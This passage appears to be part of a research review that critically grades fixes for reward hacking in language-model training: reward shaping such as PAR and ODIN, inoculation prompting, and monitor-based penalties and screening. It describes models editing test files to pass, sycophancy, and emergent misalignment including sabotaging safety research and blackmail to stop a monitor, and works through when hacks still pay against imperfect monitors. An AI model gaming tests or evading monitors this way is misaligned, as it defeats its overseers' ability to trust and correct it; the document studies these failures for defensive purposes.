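Singhal and colleagues had tried a simpler version of the same idea, adding pairs in which the losing answer came from a different prompt. This reduced the correlation with length on all three datasets, and accuracy either rose or stayed the same. But judges preferred the trained policies to standard PPO 58% of the time on Stack, and only 49% on WebGPT and 44% on RLCD. These results are a reason to want evaluations of trained policies as well as accuracy scores, though the study did not test RRM itself.

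### Preference As Reward

The fourth design leaves the reward model alone and changes how its score reaches the policy. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, call it Preference As Reward, or PAR. It compares the score r of the policy's answer with the score r_ref of an answer that the starting model gave to the same prompt:

PAR reward = σ(r − r_ref), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

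The result is the reward model's estimate of the probability that people would prefer the policy's answer to a reference answer. Fu and colleagues average this estimate over several reference answers, though they found that one was enough.

| Margin over the reference answer | PAR reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.98 |
| 6 | 0.998 |

Raising the margin from 0 to 2 increases the policy's reward by 0.38, while raising it from 4 to 6 adds less than 0.02. A hack that fools the reward model still increases the reward, but beyond a certain point the increase may not offset the KL penalty. Fu and colleagues found that the reward model's preferences stopped matching those of an outside judge above a PAR reward of about 0.8, a margin of roughly 1.4. PAR's reward keeps rising from 0.8 toward 1, so PAR weakens the incentive to enter the unreliable range without removing it.

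The design follows two principles: the reward should be bounded, and it should rise quickly at first and then level off. Fu and colleagues also prove that the variance of the total reward can't exceed 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount applied to later rewards. This is weak support for PAR in particular, because the proof works for any reward between −1 and 1, including rewards from Minmax, a simple method that rescales each score using the lowest and highest scores seen so far. The limit is also loose, at 10,000 when γ is 0.99.

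### When to stop the clock

Fu and colleagues compared PAR with seven other fixes and plain PPO on Gemma2-2B, a small open model. They saved ten checkpoints (versions of the policy) during one pass through the data. An earlier version of their paper reports results for the last checkpoint and the one with the highest win rate on a separate test set. The table shows selected win rates against the starting model on the benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length and judged by the language model DeepSeek-V3.

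| Method | Last checkpoint | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| ODIN | 0.0% | 69.0% |
| WARM | 60.7% | 70.0% |
| Minmax | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| LSC (another way of reshaping the score) | 47.6% | 72.2% |
| PAR | 70.8% | 69.4% |

PAR appears to prevent total failure in the first column, but it is slightly behind plain PPO in the second. The earlier version states that all the methods had similar peak performance and lists PAR's failure to improve the peak among its limitations. The ninth version, from November 2026, gives only the last checkpoint's results in the section that compares the methods.

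Measuring the last checkpoint is still reasonable, because a developer may stop training too late. PAR gives that developer more room for error, which Fu and colleagues describe as a wider window for early stopping. This benefit is useful but much narrower than a rise from 0.1% to 70.8% suggests.

Other claims also changed between the two versions:

| | Earlier version | November 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
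| Design principles | Two | Two |
| Variance properties claimed in the theory | Two | One |
| Base models | Gemma2-2B | Four, from 2 to 9 billion parameters |
| Hacking under GRPO | None observed | Mild in two models, sustained in one |

The abstract of the later version describes tests with four reinforcement learning algorithms. One of them, DPO, has no reward to reshape, so PAR can be used with only the other three. To save computation, Fu and colleagues compared PAR with the unshaped reward in these tests and left out Minmax, PAR's closest rival.

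PAR's clearest successes came with A2C, an algorithm that, like PPO, trains a second network to predict rewards. On Gemma2-2B, the win rate eventually fell to 0.40 with the unshaped reward but stayed near 0.74 with PAR. On Gemma2-9B, it fell to zero without PAR. On Qwen3-4B, however, PAR made little difference under PPO or A2C, and under GRPO it finished slightly behind the unshaped reward, at 0.81 against 0.84. Although the appendix contains these exceptions, the introduction says that PAR "consistently outperforms" the unshaped reward under PPO and A2C.

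The new tests also weaken the case for reward shaping in general, because DPO did better. On Llama-3.1-8B, the unshaped reward under GRPO ended at a win rate of 0.52 and PAR at 0.62, while DPO reached about 0.74. DPO also finished ahead on Gemma2-9B. These results, which Fu and colleagues report openly, suggest that a developer with a good set of preference pairs should try DPO before repairing the reward.

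### The same designs in other people's papers

A fairer assessment of a design needs results from people who did not invent it. The sample consists of two papers that compare their own method with at least one of the four designs. One is by Fu and colleagues. The other is *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, which proposes training a classifier to recognise exploitative answers and reduce their reward. Two papers are too few to estimate how well such designs usually perform. The table gives the auditing paper's results for Llama-3.1-8B.

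| Design | Result in its authors' paper | Result as someone else's comparison |
|---|---|---|
| ODIN | Rank correlation with length falls from 0.42 to 0.01; better policies at similar lengths | Fu and colleagues: win rate of 0.0% at the last checkpoint, 69.0% at the best. *Adversarial Reward Auditing*: average length falls from 341 to 192 tokens |
| InfoRM | Beats a standard reward model by 54.5% to 12.0% on prompts asking for help | *Adversarial Reward Auditing*: sycophancy falls from 67.6% to 43.7%, helpfulness from 79.2 to 65.2 |
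| RRM | RewardBench accuracy rises from 80.61% to 84.15% | None in the sample |
| PAR | Win rate of 70.8% at the last checkpoint, the highest of nine methods | None in the sample |

The results for ODIN conflict sharply. It was designed to prevent long answers, but in Fu and colleagues' test it produced the longest of any method. Its answers at the last checkpoint averaged 3,672 in length, compared with 2,008 for plain PPO and 899 for the starting model. In the auditing paper, it shortened answers more than InfoRM or an ensemble did on all three base models. The tests used different models and data, and each team trained its own version of ODIN, so any of these differences could explain the conflict. Fu and colleagues' setting was also harsh, since plain PPO collapsed in it too. They found that a KL penalty ten times stronger reduced hacking, but their main table has no row for plain PPO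 with that penalty.

The auditing paper covers three kinds of hacking: sycophancy (giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees), excessive length, and cheating on programming tests. With three base models, that makes nine settings. ODIN and InfoRM hacked less than plain PPO in all nine. On length and programming, they also beat PPO with a KL penalty on both hacking and task performance. Sycophancy was different, as the results for Llama-3.1-8B show:

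| Method | Sycophancy | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.1% | 44.8 |
| Plain PPO | 67.6% | 79.2 |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 |
| ODIN | 48.4% | 67.2 |
| InfoRM | 43.7% | 65.2 |
| Adversarial auditing | 36.4% | 78.6 |

Excluding the auditing method, lower sycophancy always came with lower helpfulness. A stronger KL penalty might have matched ODIN and InfoRM on both measures, but the table includes only one KL setting. It is therefore unclear whether the two redesigned reward models offer a better trade-off between sycophancy and helpfulness or just a more cautious one.

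It is also unclear why ODIN reduced hacking unrelated to length. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) argue in *IR³* that fixes aimed at length miss other kinds of hacking, such as cheating on tests. Yet in the auditing paper, which has the same lead author, ODIN cut cheating on programming tests from 56.9% to 38.2%. Removing the reward's link with length does not obviously explain this. ODIN may have weakened the reward more generally. A control that weakened the reward model equally through an irrelevant change could test this.

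### Whose method comes first

In the auditing paper, the authors' method ranks first among the trained models on 25 of 27 measures. The two exceptions are helpfulness scores on which plain PPO did slightly better. In Fu and colleagues' main comparison, their method, PAR, ranks first on all five quality measures at the last checkpoint. At the best checkpoint, it ranks seventh of nine on AlpacaEval and third on MT-Bench, where ODIN ranks first. ODIN and InfoRM also ranked first in the main comparisons in their own papers, so all four teams that compared their method with rivals ranked it first.

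A team can leave a rival method badly tuned without being dishonest, because it has little reason to investigate when that method does badly. Later authors are independent of the original claim, but they have their own incentive to leave competing methods badly tuned.

When a paper tests a rival method, a poor score is weaker evidence than a good one. ODIN's collapse in Fu and colleagues' test could come from poor settings, but the auditing paper found that ODIN shortened answers, and its authors gained nothing by making ODIN look good. Fu and colleagues' result for WARM deserves weight for the same reason. They averaged five reward models trained on the same data, which is close to WARM's original design, and found that this prevented most of the collapse over one pass through the data but not over two. WARM's grade can therefore rise from "not independently tested" to "supported within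 limits".

Studies that measure biases without promoting one of these designs would be more informative. *One Bias After Another*, presented at ICML in 2026, examined five strong reward models and found that biases towards length, sycophancy and overconfidence persisted, despite years of papers reporting reduced length bias. Developers may not have adopted the fixes, or may have found that they did not work well enough.

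### Grading the four designs

Tests by rival teams partly support ODIN. One team found that it shortened answers without reducing their quality on three base models, but another found that it failed completely under longer optimization. The ODIN paper claims to have almost eliminated the correlation between reward and length, but the reward model may still treat long and short answers differently.

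InfoRM is also supported within limits. It reduced hacking in all nine settings of the auditing paper, but it clearly reduced helpfulness when tested on sycophancy. All of this evidence comes from one team that has a competing method, so the grade is less secure than ODIN's grade on length.

RRM has not been independently tested. Its gain on RewardBench is in reward model accuracy, and no paper in the sample used RRM to train a policy for comparison with its own method.

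PAR has not been independently tested either. The original paper's results support the claim that it delays collapse with some models and algorithms, but not that it produces a better model than plain PPO stopped at the right time.

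## Inoculation prompting

In inoculation prompting, developers train a model with a prompt that requests or permits the reward hack, then remove that instruction before the model is used. The faulty reward stays unchanged, whereas a redesigned reward model is meant to stop the policy from being rewarded for the hack.

Researchers have claimed that inoculation prompting makes the finished model hack less, and that a model which does learn to hack is less likely to misbehave in other ways, such as deceiving users or sabotaging oversight. These claims need separate evidence, because a model can keep hacking without misbehaving in other ways.

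### Asking for the hack

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, describe the method for supervised fine-tuning, where the training answers are fixed in advance:

1. Start with answers that teach a skill and a bad habit together, such as Python functions that pass the visible test by returning the expected value.
2. Add an instruction to each prompt that asks for the habit, for instance that the code "should only work on the provided test case". Leave the answers as they are and train on them.
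3. Remove the instruction when testing or using the model.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) independently had the same idea, in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*. They suggest that it works by making the unwanted behaviour less surprising. Fine-tuning changes a model most when the training answer was unlikely. In a simple choice between hacking and answering honestly, the push towards hacking is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability of a hack before the update. If p is 0.01 with an ordinary prompt and 0.8 with a prompt that asks for the hack, the second prompt reduces 1 − p from 0.99 to 0.2, so training should change the model's general behaviour less.

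If this is right, the best instruction is one that already produces the habit before training. Wichers and colleagues recommend choosing prompts this way, and in four tests they found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 between how strongly a prompt produced the habit and how well it later worked. But in their main coding experiment, the instructions reduced hacking after training even though none of them had made the starting model hack. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) used several prompts that often failed to produce the unwanted behaviour before training, so it tested ten rephrasings of one and kept the strongest.

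### What the first two papers showed

Wichers and colleagues mostly tested the claim about hacking. They trained Qwen 2 7B on basic Python problems in which every answer was a hack, then checked its new solutions against the visible test and two hidden ones. Averaged over five runs, inoculation raised the share of correct solutions and lowered the share of hacks. All four inoculation prompts worked better than the simpler method of adding a safety instruction only at test time. With two of these prompts, the model did better than it had before training, probably because training on hacked answers still improved its ability to follow instructions and write valid code.

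The method also worked in three other settings involving sycophancy, toxic replies on Reddit, and misleading patterns in restaurant reviews. But it could be sensitive to wording. The prompt "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced sycophancy, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less effective. Preliminary experiments suggested that the protection weakens with longer training. Inoculation also made two of the six models tested more willing to misbehave when asked.

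Tan and colleagues focused on emergent misalignment. Earlier researchers had used this term for their finding that a model fine-tuned on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, can start giving harmful or deceptive answers on unrelated subjects. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on insecure code, examples of reward hacking and odd artistic preferences. In all three cases, adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced emergent misalignment.

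The inoculated models mostly kept their narrow faults. They still wrote insecure code and performed the kind of low-stakes hacks in their training data, though they cheated much less on new coding tasks. Tan and colleagues had aimed the prompt at malice in general, so this does not contradict their claim, but it shows why the two claims need separate measures.

Their simplest experiment also shows how much the test prompt matters. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on Spanish answers in capital letters, with an instruction to speak Spanish, and hoped it would learn only the capitals. With a standard test prompt, 35% of its answers were in capitalised English. Adding "Be concise" to the test prompt raised this to 75%.

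According to the subtitle of the *Inoculation Prompting* preprint, eliciting traits in training "can suppress them at test-time". The version presented as a poster at ICLR 2026 has a milder subtitle, in which the method "can reduce trait expression". Both original teams tested only supervised fine-tuning and left reinforcement learning to later work.

### Models that hack but do not go further

In reinforcement learning the model writes its own training answers, so a request to hack also changes the answers it trains on. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (Anthropic, November 2025) tested inoculation under these conditions. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), models in that study that learned to hack coding environments also began to reason about harmful goals and to sabotage safety research. When a training prompt presented hacking as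 acceptable, the models still hacked but did not develop this wider misconduct.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report that inoculation prompting reduces wider misalignment by 75–90%. This figure does not measure any reduction in hacking itself. They also cite a version that failed, in which Anthropic's researchers took finished training episodes, rewrote the prompts to permit hacking, and fine-tuned a model on the result. The model still became misaligned, especially in tests where it acted as an agent.

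According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), Anthropic's risk reports describe using the method to train Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

Jose and Stastny repeated the central comparison with Llama-3.3-70B. They used 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, described the available hacks in the prompt, and trained five models per condition. By the end of training, models that learned to hack did so in nearly 100% of answers. The misalignment score averaged ten measures, including whether the model would use blackmail to stop a monitoring system or frame a colleague for misconduct. Inoculated models scored about the same as models that had never learned to hack, while models that hacked without inoculation scored higher. The hacking rates were measured during training, when the permissive prompt was present, so this experiment does not show whether the models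 would hack without it.

Jose and Stastny also tried to teach the same permission in advance, by training Llama on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. Its answers then favoured hacking, even when challenged, but after learning to hack it became more misaligned than a model trained without the documents. Misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for ordinary hacking models. Training a model to describe hacking as acceptable therefore did not work as a substitute for putting the permission in the training prompt.

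Jose and Stastny report that Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute made another attempt to reproduce Anthropic's result and found no measurable benefit from inoculation in the models they tested. Anthropic and the institute used different training environments, and nobody has isolated the reason their results differ.

### Would a fact about honey work as well?

An inoculation prompt describes the bad habit, but it also makes the training prompts look different from the test prompts. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, argue that this difference alone can produce some of the effect, which they call conditionalization. If every training prompt includes the sentence "Honey never spoils", a model may learn to show the trained behaviour mainly when that sentence is present, so the behaviour fades when the sentence is removed,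 even though the two are unrelated.

To control for the effect of removing a prompt at test time, researchers can train another model with an irrelevant prompt and remove that too. Suppose a model shows wider misalignment in 20% of answers after ordinary fine-tuning, 12% after training with an irrelevant prompt, such as a fact about honey, and 2% after inoculation. Inoculation would appear to reduce misalignment by 18 points, but only 10 of those points would depend on the content of the inoculation prompt.

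Both original papers had included controls of this kind. Wichers and colleagues tried four unrelated coding instructions, such as "Do not write any code in C#", which worked much less well than requests to hack. Tan and colleagues wrote a placebo that closely resembled one of their inoculation prompts but left out the fault in the code, and it did not reduce wider misalignment. Riché and Warncke, who were both co-authors of Tan's paper, wanted to know whether these results held more widely. They adapted seven set-ups from the two papers and rated the evidence for each effect:

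| Set-up | Irrelevant prompts suppress a trait | Inoculation also suppresses the trait it was meant to spare |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of writing styles or languages | Strong | Strong |
| Spanish and capital letters | None; opposite effect on new tasks | Strong |
| Bad medical advice | Moderate | Strong |
| Insecure code | Moderate | Strong |
| Reward hacking examples | Moderate | Strong |
| Hard-coded Python solutions | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
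| Persuasive but toxic Reddit replies | Moderate | Moderate |

Irrelevant prompts suppressed at least one trait in five of the seven set-ups, though usually less than inoculation did. The last column is easy to misread because the trait to be spared was not always desirable. In the reward hacking set-up, that trait was hacking, because the experiment tested whether a model could learn to hack without becoming broadly misaligned. Weaker hacking is therefore evidence against selective learning in that set-up, although a developer trying to reduce hacking would want that result.

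Riché and Warncke also replaced the fixed prompt with up to thousands of rephrasings, so that no exact wording could act as a signal. This often restored the trait that inoculation was meant to spare, but it usually brought back much of the unwanted trait too. In the insecure code and reward hacking set-ups, rephrasing removed most or all of the protection against wider misalignment. Varied wording may also make the intended lesson harder to learn, so this result doesn't prove that the protection came only from a fixed signal.

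An inoculation prompt can also describe the training answers so exactly that the model produces them before any training. The model then has almost nothing to learn, and it will seem protected because training barely changed it. In the insecure code set-up, the only inoculation prompt that worked described the training answers exactly.

These replications also have limits, since each plotted result came from one seed and the models were weaker than GPT-4.1. The hard-coding experiment did not reproduce well enough to test the claim. In the Reddit experiment, the starting model scored about 0.32 for persuasiveness, compared with about 0.08 in the original, so training lowered the score instead of raising it. Riché and Warncke conclude that inoculation usually has a real effect of its own when it works well, but that some published effects are probably too large.

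One commenter on *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* was puzzled by this explanation. They had seen similar effects from irrelevant prompts, but were surprised that such prompts could reduce wider misalignment while leaving the narrow behaviour largely intact. Someone suggested in reply that training teaches the narrow behaviour directly, whereas wider misalignment is a side effect and may be easier to confine to the training prompt. Another commenter asked whether different rephrasings would have worked better. Nobody knew, but someone proposed comparing ten inoculation prompts.

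### Testing for no difference

*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* (ICML 2026) provides stronger evidence that the content of the prompt matters. The study used three models of 6.9 billion parameters, two of which had been pretrained on data chosen to encourage good behaviour. Strong inoculation prompts cut wider misalignment from 6.6–7.3% to 0.2–0.3% in all three models, and prompts that asked for the bad trait did better than placebos. Some protection remained even when the researchers restored the inoculation prompt at test time. If the prompt had worked only as a switch, restoring it should have brought the behaviour back in full.

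Their main aim was to show that the special pretraining did not interfere with inoculation. An ordinary significance test is badly suited to this, because it can fail to find a difference either when there is none or when the experiment was too small to detect one.

They used an equivalence test, in which researchers first choose a margin, the largest difference they are willing to ignore. Here the margin was 3 percentage points. If Δ is the difference between the effects of inoculation on two models, researchers test the hypothesis that Δ is −3 or lower and the hypothesis that Δ is 3 or higher. They can claim equivalence only if they reject both. At the usual 5% level, this means checking whether the 90% confidence interval for Δ lies entirely between −3 and 3.

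Suppose two experiments both estimate Δ at 1 point:

| Standard error | 90% confidence interval | Ordinary test | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 to 1.8 | Finds a difference | Supports equivalence |
| 3.0 | −3.9 to 5.9 | Finds no difference | Cannot support equivalence |

The first experiment detects a difference too small to matter, while the second says very little, even though its ordinary test finds "no difference".

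The results passed the equivalence test at all three strengths of inoculation prompt, but the 3-point margin was generous. Inoculation lowered misalignment by only 6 or 7 points, so the margin was nearly half of the whole benefit. The similar final rates, all between 0.2% and 0.3%, are more convincing than the test result.

Equivalence tests would be useful for failed fixes in general. A finding of "no measurable benefit", like the one from Golechha and colleagues, doesn't show that any benefit is negligible. A team could make that stronger claim if it set an equivalence margin in advance and then passed the test.

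### Countdown-Code and the cost in skill

The experiments on Claude and Llama measured what happened after models had learned to hack. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether inoculation reduces the hacking itself under reinforcement learning. The models had to combine a few numbers to reach a target, using each number once. A model wrote its answer in one file and could also edit the file containing the test. A hack was any submission that passed the test without solving the original puzzle, so the researchers could measure the true reward exactly.

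The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on answers from OpenAI's o4-mini, about 1.2% of which happened to be hacks. After reinforcement learning without a fix, the model hacked on 96% of problems. In the inoculation runs, they told the model in the training prompt that it could make the test accept anything. The model hacked almost every time with this prompt but almost never after it was removed. Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern.

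The intended skill suffered more. With inoculation, the share of problems solved correctly fell early in training and only partly recovered. The training algorithm, GRPO, may be part of the reason, because it compares each answer's score with the group average. If all eight answers to a problem pass by hacking, each scores 1, the average is also 1, and the model learns nothing from that problem. A prompt that makes the model hack every time may therefore deprive it of practice at the real task.

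Two simpler fixes kept more of the skill. Penalizing detected hacks let correct solutions keep increasing during training. Removing the hacked examples before fine-tuning did best, with about 78% of problems solved and hardly any hacking. But both relied on information that inoculation does not need. Every hack in this environment changed either the test or the puzzle's numbers and target, which the model should have left alone, so a program could catch it by comparing the files before and after. The researchers could also check every fine-tuning answer. Penalties and filtering would probably be less attractive where hacks are harder to detect.

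Inoculation did much less to prevent hacking in Wong's coding environment. Wong used a different model and task, and did not first fine-tune the model on examples of the hack, so the experiments don't show why one prompt nearly eliminated hacking and the other did not.

### Less flattery without more correction

A model may also stop behaving badly without learning to do something useful instead. In their sycophancy experiment, Wichers and colleagues trained a model on conversations in which a user proposed the right answer to a mathematics problem and the model praised it. They then measured how often the model endorsed wrong answers and, separately, how well it solved problems when the user had proposed no answer. Neither measure shows whether the model would correct a user who was wrong.

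*Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy*, presented at ICML 2026, measured this directly on a rebuilt version of the task. The experiment tested all 128 combinations of 16 inoculation prompts, two prompt positions and four seeds. Placing the prompt after the user's message reduced agreement with false answers by 20.9 points on average, and by 55.3 points for the best prompt. Yet the models gave a genuine correction in less than 0.6% of responses in every condition. Instead they refused, gave no usable answer, or appeared to disagree while keeping the user's mistake.

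A paper that counted only agreement could have reported a large success. The rebuilt task was designed to block shortcuts in the original, so the result is not a close replication. It shows that a lower rate of sycophancy can come entirely from answers that don't help the user.

### Prompts that bring the behaviour back

Inoculation is meant to make a model behave well when the special prompt is absent, but prompts that resemble it can undo the effect. Tan and colleagues found that telling an inoculated model "You write secure code" could bring back wider misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues, who include Tan, later tested this more systematically.

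In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data that could lead it to adopt the identity of Adolf Hitler. Without inoculation, the models claimed to be Hitler in 31% of answers when a particular formatting instruction was present. The researchers then trained ten models with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", which largely suppressed the false identity in nine of them. When they restored the prompt, the rate in those nine rose to nearly 100%. The prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!" also brought the identity back, in up to 90% of answers for some models and none for others. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters brought it back too. A different inoculation prompt worked much better, and only very similar wording brought the identity back.

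Such triggers may be hard to predict from their wording. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* found that a prompt was more likely to revive the behaviour if it produced internal activity similar to the training prompt's. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented word as the signal and found that synonyms, or even a statement that the signal did not apply, often revived misalignment. The effect's strength varied widely between seeds.

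This could matter for coding assistants. A user's instruction "do not cheat on the tests" means the opposite of a typical inoculation prompt but shares much of its vocabulary. None of these studies tested that instruction on a model inoculated through reinforcement learning, so the risk is plausible but unmeasured.

Training on a model's own answers seems to help. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, using an inoculation prompt that described this behaviour. When they restored the prompt after training, the model was misaligned in 21.6% of answers if another model had written its training data, but in 11.6% if it had written the data itself. Training on its own data also meant that similar and opposite prompts no longer caused any misalignment. Including written reasoning in the training data also helped. In DeepSeek-V3.1, misalignment under the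 original prompt was 18.4% without reasoning and 3.1% with it, although the 18.4% figure came from a slightly different set-up.

*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) proposes adding good examples under a wide range of other prompts, including neutral, unrelated and opposite ones. These examples train the model not to associate those prompts with bad behaviour. This addresses the known triggers directly but requires a supply of clean examples.

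### Why the results differ

The main tests used different training methods and often measured different things:

| Test | Training | Behaviour measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wichers and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Hacking without the prompt | Fell, with most skill kept |
| Tan and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Wider misalignment | Fell sharply |
| Anthropic, as reported by Dubiński and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | Wider misalignment | Fell by 75–90% |
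| Jose and Stastny | Reinforcement learning | Wider misalignment | Close to models that never hacked |
| Golechha and colleagues, as reported by Jose and Stastny | Reinforcement learning | Wider misalignment | No measurable benefit |
| Khalifa and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | Hacking without the prompt | Nearly eliminated, at a cost in skill |
| Wong | Reinforcement learning | Hacking without the prompt | Modest and variable reduction |

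The training method helps to explain the loss of skill. An inoculation prompt cannot change the answers in a supervised fine-tuning dataset, but in reinforcement learning it can make the model hack sooner and more often, which leaves fewer honest attempts to learn from. Wichers and colleagues suggested that developers might avoid this by having the model answer the ordinary prompt and adding the inoculation prompt only when they update the model. Anthropic's successful version used the same prompt for both steps.

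Some results seem to contradict each other because the studies used different measures. Jose and Stastny's models hacked in almost every training answer, while Khalifa and colleagues' models almost never hacked at test time, but both teams could report success because they were testing different claims. The prompt used for testing also matters, since a model can look well behaved under a standard prompt and badly behaved under one that resembles its training.

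The prompt remains the least predictable part of inoculation. Changing one word made a prompt fail in Wichers and colleagues' sycophancy test, and two prompts meant to inoculate against the same false identity left very different triggers behind. A paper that tries many prompts and reports only the best could therefore make inoculation look much more dependable than it is. Wichers and colleagues avoided this by showing their best and worst prompts in the main text and the rest in an appendix.

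### Grading the two claims

The evidence supports, within limits, the claim that inoculation reduces hacking. Two independent teams found a reduction under reinforcement learning, but one found only modest protection and both found some loss of skill. Neither team showed that the hack remains absent under prompts that resemble the training prompt.

The claim that inoculation stops hacking from spreading to other misconduct is also supported within limits. Jose and Stastny confirmed it with a different model and their own environment, although Jose had co-authored Tan's original paper. The UK AI Security Institute's result is evidence against it, and the experiments on triggers show that protection under ordinary prompts can be incomplete. Anthropic's figure of 75–90% has not been independently tested, because it comes from the company's own models and production environments.

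## Penalties and screening based on a monitor

Inoculation prompting lets the model keep the reward it earns by hacking, whereas monitor-based fixes are meant to remove it. A penalty subtracts from the reward for answers the monitor flags, which teaches the model to avoid them. Screening leaves those answers out of the training update, so the model learns nothing from them.

A monitor can miss a hack, which then keeps its full reward, or raise a false alarm, which penalizes or discards honest work. A single accuracy figure combines both errors, so monitors with the same accuracy can have very different effects.

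### Wong's benchmark

*Steering RL Training* compares both methods in the environment where Qwen3-4B can replace the function that tests its code. Training lasted 200 steps, with 256 answers per step. Code that passed earned 3 points, plus 0.5 for the right format, and a penalty subtracted 3 points. Wong ran each setting with three seeds and compared the results with untreated models, which hacked in about 79% of their answers, and with models trained without the loophole.

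The perfect monitor used the full Leetcode tests to identify every hack. The simulated monitors used the same labels with some flipped at random, so that 90% or 70% were correct. The probe was a small classifier, trained on hacked and honest answers, that took the model's internal activity as input. The judge was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which read each answer and answered yes or no.

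| Monitor | Accuracy during training | With a penalty | With screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | About 0% hacking | 0.9% hacking |
| Probe | 80% | 0% hacking | One of three runs hacked |
| Judge | About 50% | No run above 20% hacking | Two of three runs hacked |

The probe did better than the simulated monitor with 90% accuracy, whose penalties failed in one run and left an average hacking rate of 15%. Wong suggests that the probe may have detected early signs of hacking, but the accuracy figures are also misleading. Each run with the probe penalty produced about 51,000 answers, at most three of them hacks, so the probe's 80% accuracy during training mostly measures how often it correctly classified honest answers, not how well it detected hacks.

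The judge caught roughly 85–95% of hacks despite its low accuracy, so it must have flagged much honest work. Models trained with the judge learned less about coding than those trained with the probe or the perfect monitor. Across all monitors, lower accuracy was associated with weaker coding. At the same accuracy, the loss of coding skill was 2.3 percentage points smaller with screening than with penalties.

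### How a hack can pay despite a 90% accurate monitor

The simulated 90% monitor misses one hack in ten. A successful hack earns 3.5 points and loses 3 when flagged, so its average reward is 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8. An ordinary wrong answer earns only 0.5, so on a problem that the model cannot solve, hacking earns more on average than an honest attempt. Wong calculates that a penalty of 4 points would lower the average reward for a hack to −0.1, but false alarms would then do more damage.

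Honest attempts can still have a higher average reward than hacking. If the monitor wrongly flags 10% of honest answers, the average reward is 3.2 for a correct answer and 0.2 for a wrong one. A model that solves a share s of the problems therefore averages 0.2 + 3s for honest attempts, which equals the 0.8 for hacking when s is 20%. Qwen3-4B solved about 20% of the training problems before training, so the two strategies had nearly equal average rewards at the start. By the time hacking usually emerged, the model solved about 35%, which raises the average for honest attempts to 1.25.

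This calculation doesn't predict every result. With the 70% monitor, a hack earns 1.4 points on average, while honest attempts by a model that solves 20% of problems earn 0.2. Yet none of the three runs with that penalty ended above 20% hacking. Early luck may also matter, because the model hardly ever tries the loophole at first. In the failed 90% run, the monitor missed a few hacks at around step 50, and they briefly earned more than the average answer.

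Screening can also fail when the monitor removes more than half of the answers, because each hack it misses then has more influence on the next update. Most honest answers to these hard problems are wrong, so the hack may be one of the few remaining answers with a high reward. In one probe run, hacks soon made up the vast majority of what the model was learning from.

### Did the monitors improve coding?

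Models trained with the perfect monitor became better at coding than models trained without the loophole. This was surprising because the second group was supposed to show how much skill there was to learn.

*Steering RL Training* offers two possible explanations. Models might try to write their own evaluation functions even when no loophole exists, which would be hard to spot because the functions could have any name. Alternatively, hacking might be correlated with poor reasoning in general, so discouraging hacking would improve the model's other work.

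A third possibility is that the difference came from chance variation between training runs. Wong's test for the difference (p < 0.01) pooled the three models in each group and compared average scores on individual problems. The result is good evidence that these particular models differed, but much weaker evidence that another three training runs would differ in the same direction. Even if all three monitored models had beaten all three models trained without the loophole, that ordering would occur by chance one time in 20.

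Wong also concluded that an imperfect monitor could match training without the loophole, because a perfect monitor had done better than that training. This conclusion is less secure if the perfect monitor's advantage came from differences between runs.

### What three runs can show

Most runs in the benchmark either showed little or no hacking or rose to hacking rates of 40–60%, so an average can be a rate that no run produced. For example, the 15% average for the 90% monitor would fit two runs near zero and one near 45%. The share of runs that fail is more useful than the average to a developer who plans to train one model.

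If a fix fails in a share f of runs, the chance that n runs all stay clean is (1 − f)ⁿ. A fix that fails 30% of the time will look perfect in three runs with probability 0.7³, or 34%. Solving (1 − f)³ = 0.05 gives the upper 95% bound on the failure rate after three clean runs, which is 63%.

The table applies these calculations to eight studies of fixes discussed here. The studies aren't a random sample, and papers that draw attention to repeated runs may be overrepresented. The counts are training runs per setting in a main experiment, except for Dubiński and colleagues' ten, which come from their experiment on false identities. Sahoo and colleagues report no repeats, so the table lists one run for them.

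| Runs | Studies | Chance that a fix failing 30% of the time looks perfect | Upper bound on failure rate if every run is clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sahoo and colleagues; Riché and Warncke | 70% | 95% |
| 3 | *Steering RL Training* | 34% | 63% |
| 4 | *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* | 24% | 53% |
| 5 | Wichers and colleagues; Jose and Stastny | 17% | 45% |
| 10 | Dubiński and colleagues; Wong and colleagues | 3% | 26% |

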